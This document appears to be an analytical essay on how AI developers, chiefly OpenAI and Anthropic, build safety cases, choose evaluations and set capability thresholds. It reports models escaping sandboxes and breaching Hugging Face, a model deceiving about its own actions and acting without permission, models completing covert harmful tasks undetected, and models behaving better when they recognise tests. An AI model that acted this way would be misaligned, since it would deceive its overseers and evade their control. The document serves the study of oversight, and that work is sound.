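Under the September guidelines, a developer should write a safety case before it starts reinforcement learning on a frontier model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Several senior people, such as the head of the research group, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review it, and any of them can veto the run. The managers in charge of the run are accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.

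Giving each reviewer a veto blocks more dangerous runs, but it also blocks more safe ones. If each of three reviewers independently misses a serious flaw 30% of the time, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. If each also wrongly rejects 10% of safe runs, together they block about 27% of them. The benefit will be smaller in practice, because the reviewers read the same document and may make the same mistake.

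OpenAI enforces part of this process in software, as Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs*. When a research job runs a model as an agent, staff must link the job to an approved safety case. A central service called Control Room gives the job an identifier, which the software that runs the model checks before producing any output. If someone has stopped the job or Control Room is down, the software rejects the request. OpenAI put the check in this software because all jobs reach a model through the same few routes, while researchers constantly change their jobs' code.

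The value of the approval depends on the quality of the safety case. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning. For the later stages, the safety review considers whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and the access it will have.

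In autumn 2026, OpenAI was planning to release GPT-6.1 Astra but found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The company cancelled the release and hoped to train the underlying model further, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The decision is evidence that testing can stop a release. But the previous Astra was less than a month old, so OpenAI gave up less than it would have with nothing new to sell.

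Outsiders can check little of this. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would work inside the company as assessors. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes concerns from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack. Under these limits, an assessor can test a claim in a safety case but may never learn that an engineer disagreed with it. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

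According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI also proposed, on 30 November, that developers across the industry show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems, starting with whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The proposal would set common benchmarks using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. Perplexity helps with scheduling because developers can forecast it fairly well from the size of a planned training run, before there is a model to test. But it is only a rough guide to danger, since two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in their ability to break into computers.

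### How OpenAI restarted its research in summer 2026

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI had to apply new safeguards to research that was already under way. It first paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a job could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. Fairly quickly, it restored a more limited and secure way to run code. It then reviewed individual workloads, some of which needed further changes before they could resume.

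On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capabilities. It applied its highest level of security to all work on Astra and to all other cyber research. It required stronger sandboxes for untrusted code, and network controls designed so that breaking into one service would not be enough to reach the internet. It gave safety and alignment work priority for the new environments.

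An invented example shows why it makes sense to stop all workloads first and then open a limited path for some of them. Suppose a developer has 200 workloads, eight of them unsafe, and can check ten a day. If it stops everything until checked, each workload waits 10.5 days on average, and the developer loses 2,100 workload-days of research. If it lets everything run during the checks, it loses no research but runs unsafe workloads for 84 workload-days. Stopping is better if one day of an unsafe workload does more harm than losing 25 workload-days of ordinary research. The developer can reduce that loss by keeping everything stopped for two days while engineers build a secure path that 120 of the workloads can safely use, and then checking the other 80. It then loses 760 workload-days, almost two-thirds less.

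There is also a good argument for doing safety work first. OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment before it went ahead with its largest run, and only alignment research could provide it. Leaving that research until last would have delayed everything that depended on it. Applying the strictest rules to the most capable models also focuses engineers' limited time on the models whose escape would do the most damage.

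But safety work can be as dangerous as any other research. The models that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of their cyber capabilities, and OpenAI had removed their usual protections for it. If a developer moves such tests first, they will run in an environment whose security has had little testing. It would be safer to start with safety work that needs no dangerous abilities, such as studying a weaker model's honesty, and to move the cyber tests once the environment has withstood some attacks. This also removes a temptation for researchers to label their projects as safety work so that they are moved sooner.

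Another weakness of checking workloads one by one is that it makes exceptions more likely. OpenAI reduced the connections through which its models might reach the internet but kept some for services that handle measurements, logs and passwords. Its testing agents later found weaknesses in almost all of these services, as Business Standard reported in *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Banning all connections would have caused more disruption at first but left engineers with fewer services to defend.

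### Minimum safeguards for AI that does AI research

Planning ahead matters most when AI systems carry out AI research, because they could shorten the time available for building everything else. Clymer and colleagues propose a minimum set of four safeguards, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. They treat two thresholds as deadlines, with two safeguards due by each.

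A developer reaches the first threshold when AI agents automate most of its research and engineering. This means that giving up the agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, its staff should thoroughly understand how its models are trained, tested and judged safe, even if agents do much of the work. The developer should also have tools that catch agents misusing compute, for example to run unauthorised training or look for ways around the monitors. Both safeguards have to withstand agents that try to defeat them, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

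The second threshold is the point where agents could quickly improve AI systems, for example within a year, until those systems could cause a catastrophe. The agents would need only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills and less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training. By this point, a developer should be promptly telling its government about new catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. Its security should also be strong enough to prevent well-resourced attackers from stealing its models and the models from copying themselves out of its systems. Clymer and colleagues think this threshold might never be reached, and they offer no specific way to measure it.

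They also say that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) cites OpenAI's goal of having a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. To have safety practices ready by then, OpenAI would need to start preparing them by March 2026 at the latest. A developer that waited for clear proof that agents had taken over its research would start far too late. Clymer and colleagues suggest tracking earlier signs, such as how much code agents write and how long a task they can complete, and strengthening controls step by step as these grow.

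OpenAI's proposals overlap with this set. It wants international standards for measuring progress towards self-improving AI, for human oversight of automated research and for reporting incidents, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. These would not automatically require a licence or government approval before release. Reporting an incident is a weaker duty than disclosing a risk, because it begins only after something has gone wrong. Security against theft, probably the slowest of the four safeguards to build, is missing from NDTV Profit's list. Clymer and colleagues set conditions for automated research without ruling any of it out. OpenAI goes further here, holding that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely, as Business Today reported in *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set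 global rules*.

The European Union's code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. This gives developers a reason to assess that ability, but listing it does not set a deadline for any particular safeguard.

Control Room covers part of the second safeguard, since it can block unauthorised jobs from running a model. An agent that had taken over a server might still find other ways to use the chips. Clymer and colleagues accept that AI can help with security, but they don't want developers to rely on AI systems to judge safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. Before agents take over most of the research, a developer that follows this advice has to train or hire people who can understand that evidence.

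### Quick stopgaps and lasting fixes

A measure that is quick to build and easy to undo should often come first. Suppose a weakness causes one unit of expected loss a week. A lasting fix would take 26 weeks and remove 90% of the loss, while a stopgap would take the same engineers two weeks and remove half of it. A developer that builds only the lasting fix loses 26.2 units by week 28. One that builds the stopgap first and then the fix loses 15. If the second developer finishes the fix late, its 11.2-unit advantage shrinks by 0.4 units for each week of delay and disappears after 28 weeks.

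A stopgap can delay the full fix, because incidents become rarer, managers feel less pressure to finish the job and the engineers move to other projects. Mowshowitz raised this danger in July 2026, after OpenAI had withdrawn an internal model from its staff to build new safeguards. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, he praised the withdrawal but argued that a company that keeps patching each new symptom is "sitting on a time bomb", because the models are still inclined to get round their restrictions and are becoming better at it. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he left, similarly thinks that fixing problems only as they appear will fail once AI agents are autonomous. He wants the kind of backup systems that nuclear plants have, as The News International reported in *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

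Stopgaps can still prevent serious harm. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident with its expanded monitoring switched on, the alarm came more than 30 hours before the breach. Such monitoring would have given staff time to act even though the sandbox had failed. The most thorough fix may also cost too much. In *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler said that physically separating data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would justify it.

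OpenAI chose a middle option, an offline copy of the web, which took real engineering but lets researchers stay where they are. A model still got out in September through a misconfiguration of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI has since reserved substantial compute to attack its own defences continuously. It plans to keep training offline until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget notes that it has not explained what those safeguards would be.

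Before the stopgap goes live, a developer can protect the lasting fix by giving it its own engineers and a finish date. This works for isolation, where engineers can estimate how long the work will take. Nobody can give a reliable date for solving the misalignment that Mowshowitz describes, so the developer can instead keep the model at its present stage, or move it back one stage as OpenAI did in July, and set the date of the next stage only when it has the evidence to pass the review.

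## Choosing which safety tests to run when time is short

Most of the evidence for such a review comes from tests, and developers rarely have time to run every test they want. They usually start with cheap automated tests, which can sometimes rule out a danger within a day. If those tests can't rule it out, experts work with the model and judge how much it helps them. Long studies of people using the model and assessments by outside organisations usually come last because they take the most time. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for companies whose models are behind the most advanced ones, also starts with low-cost evaluations.

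A model that can't answer basic questions about viruses is very unlikely to help anyone make one, so a low score on a good automated test may be enough to rule out that risk, but a high score doesn't show whether the model could help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, whose public version is called Fable 5.1, reports scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable, and 0.58 on a set of virology questions where experts average 0.22. Anthropic considers such tests necessary but not sufficient, so it also had people work with the model.

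Biologists rated the model's help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time. In another exercise, biologists and specialists in language models had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of other biologists, which suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise. But the expert testers also found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and dose figures that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these mistakes. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. The automated scores alone could not have supported that judgement.

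### What a quick screen saves and what it misses

Suppose that a one-day screen clears 60% of models and that the other 40% need a full test lasting 20 days. The average testing time is

1 + 0.4 × 20 = 9 days,

compared with 20 days if every model takes the full test. No single model takes nine days, though. A model that passes the screen is finished in one day and a model that fails it takes 21, so a developer that promises a release date based on the average will miss it 40% of the time.

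The screen takes one day per model and saves 20 days for each model it clears, so it saves time only if it clears more than one in 20. As models improve, it will clear fewer. If it clears 10% of models, testing takes an average of 19 days per model. If it clears 2%, the average is 20.6 days, which is longer than the 20 days needed without a screen. Anthropic dropped its automated tests of AI research ability for Mythos 5.1 because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them.

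A developer short of calendar time can start the screen and the full test together and stop the full test if the screen clears the model. This cuts the average time to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 8.6 days, but specialists then spend a day testing each model that the screen clears. If specialists' hours are scarcer than calendar time, the screen should come first.

Now suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, the screen wrongly clears 5% of dangerous models, and the full test never makes a mistake. For 1,000 models, the results are as follows.

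| Result of the screen | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 5 | 595 | 600 |
| Sent to the full test | 95 | 305 | 400 |

The screen saves 11,000 days and lets five dangerous models through, or one for every 2,200 days saved. If each day of delay costs $1 million, the screen is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model would do less than $2.2 billion of harm.

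A stricter screen might clear 40% of models and miss only 1% of the dangerous ones. The average would then be 13 days per model. This screen takes 4,000 more days per 1,000 models than the looser one and catches four more dangerous models, or 1,000 days per extra catch. At $1 million a day, the looser screen is best if a dangerous release does less than $1 billion of harm, and the stricter one is best between $1 billion and $7 billion. Above $7 billion, every model should take the full test.

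A developer has to measure the 5% error rate deliberately, for example by running the screen on models it already knows are dangerous. It can't learn the rate from experience, because if it screens ten models a year, it will miss a dangerous one only about once in 20 years.

### Tests that could change a decision

A test is worth its time only if some possible result would change what the developer does. The value of information is how much better the developer expects to do by learning the result before deciding. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, a dangerous model would cause $100 million of harm, and a $4 million filter would prevent all of it. Without a test, the developer should add the filter, because $4 million is less than the expected loss of $10 million. With a perfect test, the developer would add the filter only if the model was dangerous, which lowers the expected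 cost to $400,000. The developer should therefore pay up to $3.6 million for the test, including the cost of the delay.

Suppose the test never raises a false alarm but misses 40% of dangerous models. A model that passes still has a 4.3% chance of being dangerous, and the expected loss of $4.3 million is more than the filter costs. The developer would add the filter whatever the result, so it should skip the test.

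Anthropic applies similar reasoning when its safeguards are already in place. It can't be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon, but it treats the model as if it could. A long trial to settle the question would change little unless Anthropic were prepared to relax its filters after a reassuring result. The trial still has some value because the filters also block legitimate research, which relaxing them could allow.

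In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz asks what results would have changed Anthropic's decisions about its November 2026 model. Graders of that model's biology exercises estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that the model was still below its higher biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed but wanted to know what number would have crossed it. A developer that can't answer this before an exercise may find a reason to proceed whatever the result, in which case it could have spent the experts' time elsewhere. It can avoid this by writing down in advance what it will do for each range of results.

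More testing is most useful when the existing evidence is close to a threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. According to Mowshowitz, its estimate for Mythos 5.2 was 1.88 times, with a 95% range of 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 recalculations reached 2 or more. Another week on this measurement could have changed the answer, but a week of testing for a danger far below its threshold probably would not have. Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold. The day after its release, the company said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models.

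### When an earlier model's results still apply

A developer can save the most time by not repeating tests whose answers it already has. If a stronger model could not do something dangerous, a weaker one of the same kind probably can't either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its risk assessment partly on the model being no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. When a model does not advance the frontier, Anthropic also leaves out trials of how much the model helps people, because they are unlikely to change the assessment.

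However, a measure of overall ability can miss a sharp improvement in one skill. In one of Anthropic's security tests, Mythos 5.1 found weaknesses in software about as often as Opus 5 (in 78.7% of trials, compared with 79.4%), but it turned them into the most serious kind of attack on 17 targets, compared with four for Opus 5. A developer that compared the models only on finding weaknesses would have missed this difference.

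Test results showing that a model behaves well are harder to carry over to its successor than results showing that it lacks an ability. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than the previous version, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a higher alignment risk than for earlier Sonnet models, though the risk is still very low. Developers therefore need to repeat alignment tests even for a modest upgrade.

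Earlier results also lose their value when people use a model in a new way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the internal model the company withdrew from its staff had been trained for very long tasks. The model had failed in ways that existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI used these failures to design new tests. A model that works for longer has more opportunities to do something unwanted. If it does so once in 10,000 steps on average, the problem will appear in about 1% of 100-step tasks but 63% of 10,000-step tasks, so a set of short tests could easily miss it.

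Small increases in risk can also add up across releases. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1's alignment risk as an update to a report it had published in August, checking which of the report's claims the new model weakened. One claim was that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. On one test, Mythos 5.1 completed hidden harmful tasks without detection up to 22% of the time, compared with 15% for Mythos Preview, an earlier model, against the weaker monitor then in use. Anthropic decided that the claim still held. Mowshowitz thinks this method is unavoidable when releases are so frequent, but he worries that a company will dismiss each small change in turn. If five successive models each raise the risk by 15%, it doubles, even though no single increase looks alarming. Comparing every model with the same fixed starting point would show the total increase.

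### How long developers spend on testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, to test its models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats the account and quotes a current tester who thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious. Some researchers at the company said it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons. OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety, used automated tools and tested near-final versions of its models.

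Automation can save time without weakening a test, but it can't replace the hours that experts need to find an unusual attack. Testing a near-final version leaves the last changes to the model unchecked. A few days after the report, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set criteria for the dangers the company would prioritise. Each danger had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement qualified, while persuasion moved to other company policies. Such a list saves testing time, but it may leave out dangers because they are hard to measure.

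In 2026, developers rarely published how long they tested their models. Anthropic gave METR access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. That is far shorter than six months, but it covers only one outside group's work on a single risk, so we can't tell from these two figures how much total testing time has fallen.

Anthropic published the system cards for Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on 30 June, 24 July and 1 September 2026. The gaps of 24 and 39 days are both shorter than an eight-week laboratory trial. Developers can partly get round this by testing early. METR found that their policies typically call for tests during training, as well as before and after release. Anthropic tests several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, and looks at the trend as well as the final result. Most of its biology testers used an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 without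 the usual safeguards. Anthropic suspects that this version was somewhat worse at scientific judgement than the finished model, so it is slightly less confident in the results.

### What outside evaluators can do in the time they get

METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It ran only three sets of tasks itself. The model did very well at training a small language model quickly, a task where success is easy to measure, but fell short of experts in open-ended research. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR said its work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds.

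No outside group could repeat 212 benchmarks in ten days, and it would learn more from running tasks the developer has not tried, or from checking a few of the scores that matter most to the decision. It would still depend on the developer for the other results. Mowshowitz thinks METR ran so few tests on Mythos 5.2 that its evidence was close to anecdotal. METR also received an early version that was better at AI research than the released model, so a reassuring result is safer to rely on, but a worrying one is harder to interpret.

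Sometimes evaluators get no access before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Britain's AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 in advance, although it had tested the previous Mythos. Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations after an incident during the institute's tests, but eWeek found no clear explanation for the different treatment. The institute, METR and Frontier Design did test the next version, Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

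Evaluators of capable models also need secure test environments. One of Anthropic's partners saw Mythos 5.1 use a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but any time an outside group spends securing its environment reduces the few days it has for testing.

### When models recognise tests

Quick screens are too simple to catch some dangers. A model may refuse a harmful request at first but agree after several follow-up questions, as Anthropic noted in a November 2026 paper described by Business Standard. In one of the paper's examples, a user disguises a romance scam as help for a widowed relative. Longer simulated conversations can expose this kind of failure, but they use more compute.

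It is harder to correct for models that behave better when they recognise they are being tested. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising tests about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising a test, the model misbehaved more in some cases, though it remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. By April 2026, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from one audit, according to *Overview*, a summary of its system card. The two figures come from different measurements, so they don't establish a trend. Anthropic said in June that Mythos 5 did not always put its thoughts about being tested into words.

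Suppose a model takes unauthorised actions in 10% of real tasks but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 30% of tests, the developer will measure a rate of 7%. If it recognises 90%, the measured rate will be 1%, and a developer with a limit of 2% will approve the model. Running ten times as many similar tests would make the estimate more precise but leave it near 1%. The developer could throw out every test in which the model voices suspicion, but if the model does so in only half the tests it recognises, the measured rate rises to 1.8%, still below the limit.

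A recent improvement is hard to interpret because the model may have recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Opus 5.5 was less suspicious and had a similar rate of 3.3%, so recognition probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

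Records of ordinary use are a useful check because the model sees fewer signs that it is being tested, but they take time to build up. Anthropic considered its evidence on Mythos 5.1's alignment somewhat weaker than its evidence on Mythos 5's, partly because employees had used the newer model less. A developer that shortens internal use before release therefore loses some of the evidence that could make up for the limits of its quick screens.

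### The evidence OpenAI asks for before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out September 2026 guidelines that require structured safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. They cover technical safeguards, how the company should operate, and how it should investigate incidents.

Evidence about alignment comes before containment and monitoring. In Mowshowitz's outline of the guidelines, developers begin with the training environments and graders. They review the training data, adjust the graders and analyse previous runs. The aim, according to the Indian Express, is to avoid rewarding a model for reaching its goal in unintended ways. Developers then use tests, including worst-case scenarios, to measure the model's alignment, and track whether it recognises or games those tests.

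It is practical to begin here because much of this evidence exists before the run starts. Reviewers can read the training tasks and the records of earlier runs while the new model's chips are still doing other work. If they find a task that rewards cheating, they can remove it before it affects the model. Developers should still use a strong sandbox, even if the alignment results are good.

The guidelines also call for blocking thresholds on test recognition, so that a model that recognises too many tests can't simply continue. Setting a threshold commits the developer, before it sees the result, to acting on it. Developers have to measure recognition in the model's internal activity as well as its written reasoning, in case training has taught the model not to write down its suspicions that it is being tested.

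The operational guidelines include a pre-mortem, in which staff offer dissenting views by imagining that the run has gone wrong and explaining why. They also include a way to roll a model back to an earlier version and an account of the remaining risks. Mowshowitz calls the full list a good one but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt to break the rules as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it or the model gave up. This would give developers much more evidence. For example, if containment stops 99 of 100 attempts, a developer that counts only successful escapes will record one incident instead of 100.

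## Raising safeguards as models become more capable

A developer that can't apply its strictest safeguards to every model can reserve them for models that cross a capability threshold. Anthropic published the first policy based on such if-then commitments in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI.

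### From a definition to a working safeguard

The developer first has to define the ability closely enough that two people looking at the same evidence would agree on whether a model has it. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Footnotes specify that the weapon would have to be capable of causing a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and that the team using the model might have millions of dollars and several recent PhDs but lack expertise that perhaps only hundreds of people have. They also set the baseline as a world with only the AI models of 2023, so small gains from one model to the next still add up.

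Safeguards take time to build, so the developer also needs a warning level below the threshold. Suppose successive models' scores on a test of some dangerous ability rise by 1.5 points a week, and the threshold is 80. The developer tests every six weeks, and the safeguard takes 16 weeks to build. In the worst case, a model passes the warning level just after a test, and the safeguard is ready 6 + 16 = 22 weeks later. By then scores have risen by 22 × 1.5 = 33 points, so the warning level should be 80 − 33 = 47. If progress doubles to three points a week, scores rise from 47 to 80 in 11 weeks, and the safeguard could be 11 weeks late.

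Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because its tests could not support such exact predictions. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, having found that the shorter interval led teams to put frequency ahead of quality. Less frequent testing saves specialists' time but requires an earlier warning. In the example, testing every 12 weeks lowers the warning level from 47 to 38, so engineers have to start building sooner.

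When a test result reaches the threshold, the developer applies the stricter safeguards and then has to confirm that they work on all the traffic they are supposed to cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the filters Anthropic introduced against biological weapons in May 2025 did not run for eleven months on conversations with the contractors who help train its models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging. About 50,000 people had this access, and the vetting by outside vendors was often too weak to stop even an amateur attacker.

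Anthropic later had a model search the conversations. Staff read the 62 high-risk ones that didn't come from its own teams or deliberate attack exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company now considers similar undiscovered gaps more likely. It also corrected its February 2026 risk rating from very low to low.

Attacking the filters would not have revealed this gap. Anthropic reports in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that an automated system matched or beat the best human attackers in all 24 comparisons of attacks on its biology filters. The system needed a day or two, while the human competition had taken weeks or months. That makes it much faster to confirm that a filter resists attack, but someone still has to list every route by which people reach the model and send a test request through each one.

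### What early and late triggers cost

A threshold saves capacity only if few models cross it. Suppose monitoring takes 500 specialist hours per model each year, or 5,000 for a developer with ten models. If the developer spends 100 hours testing each model and monitors only the two that cross the threshold, the total falls to 2,000. If eight cross it, the total is 5,000 and the threshold saves no time.

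Starting a safeguard too late can cost far more than starting it too early. Suppose a safeguard costs $200,000 a week to run and prevents $4 million of expected loss a week once a model has the dangerous ability. Starting it five weeks late costs $19 million on balance, while starting it five weeks early wastes $1 million. The developer should therefore set a low threshold for starting the safeguard.

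But the safeguard may also occupy the company's only biosecurity specialists, whose other work could prevent $3 million of loss a week. Starting five weeks early now costs $16 million and starting five weeks late only $4 million, so it makes sense to wait for stronger evidence. A developer that counts its spending on safeguards but not its specialists' time will start them too soon.

### Anthropic's change from fixed levels to separate plans

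Anthropic's first policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because the company expected to know more by the time it needed them. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

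In May 2025 Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for the first time. It tightened security, ran filters in real time, exempted some users from the filters, and used more powerful classifiers to look for attacks afterwards. Anthropic applied these safeguards as a precaution. Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, although it had not shown that the models were over the threshold.

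In the same month, the company amended the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger came from many users getting past the filters, and that a few employees capable of stealing the model would not change the risk much. The argument is plausible, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has narrowed a standard because the evidence changed or because the company now had to meet it.

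Anthropic reviewed its policy in February 2026, when it published version 3.0. It thought the policy had pushed staff to build better filters, at a reasonable cost, because launches depended on them. But the thresholds were vaguer than expected. The company could act on its own suspicions, but these were weak grounds for asking rivals and governments to act too. The US government had also become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety rules, and a single company might not be able to reach the higher safeguard levels alone. RAND, a research organisation, has defined five levels of security for model weights and considers the fifth "currently not possible".

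Anthropic also described a collective action problem. It said that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace of development and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Since version 3.0, the policy has therefore separated Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on other developers, from what it thinks every developer should do. The July 2026 edition has four thresholds.

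| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Models significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Models replace scarce experts in making new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the likeliest routes to an attack | Protect against well-funded teams, probably with RAND's fourth level of security |
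| Misaligned models could commit sabotage in high-stakes settings | Publish the models' abilities, the monitoring and the level of risk | Make a strong argument that models will not carry out such sabotage |
| Models automate or dramatically speed up research | Complete ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, and test alignment systematically | Make a strong argument that covers outside attackers, the models themselves and insiders up to the chief executive |

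Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many readers had thought. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because doing so would lead to expensive work or a pause. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it could relax if others fell short, but now starts from weaker ones that it will add to if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

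Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first, and they still think it makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. A pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and they don't expect a report admitting high risk to do the same. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it would break. They also suggest that the company could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, which would protect them when capacity runs short.

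Other critics think Anthropic broke a commitment. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who said that version 3.0 abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of decisions that included using aggressive biology filters and delaying the Mythos model. Anthropic did give something up in these decisions, but it made them case by case, so nobody can hold it to the next one as they could to a public commitment.

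The goals in the new roadmap are explicitly not hard commitments. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the first deadline for its most ambitious security research from 15 May to 30 September, because it thought the same resources would do more good in a broad programme of smaller security improvements. This was a reasonable decision, and in October the company said it had broadly met the goal, although it had not focused on the accompanying physical security. With the same shortage of staff, a binding if-then rule could have forced Anthropic to delay a model rather than the safeguard.

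### When the threshold moves

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February 2026. In April it clarified what it meant by a doubling of AI progress and said it remained free to pause. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

The May 2026 revision had a greater effect on when safeguards apply, because it narrowed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons from models that could significantly help attackers to models that could replace scarce expertise. The Next Web reports that in August Anthropic said its models may give significant help to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. Those models might have met the old threshold.

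In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts that replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario, but he worries about considering only that one. He now expects any leading developer to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to act on an obvious danger that falls short of a threshold. He would allow companies to loosen their rules on good evidence, but thinks they should need a much better reason than they do now, particularly when a model is about to trigger the rule.

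Following a badly written rule uses up scarce effort, but a company that can rewrite the rule just before a release will find it easy to convince itself that the rule was badly written. It could remove most of this temptation by applying any looser version only to models whose training has not yet begun.

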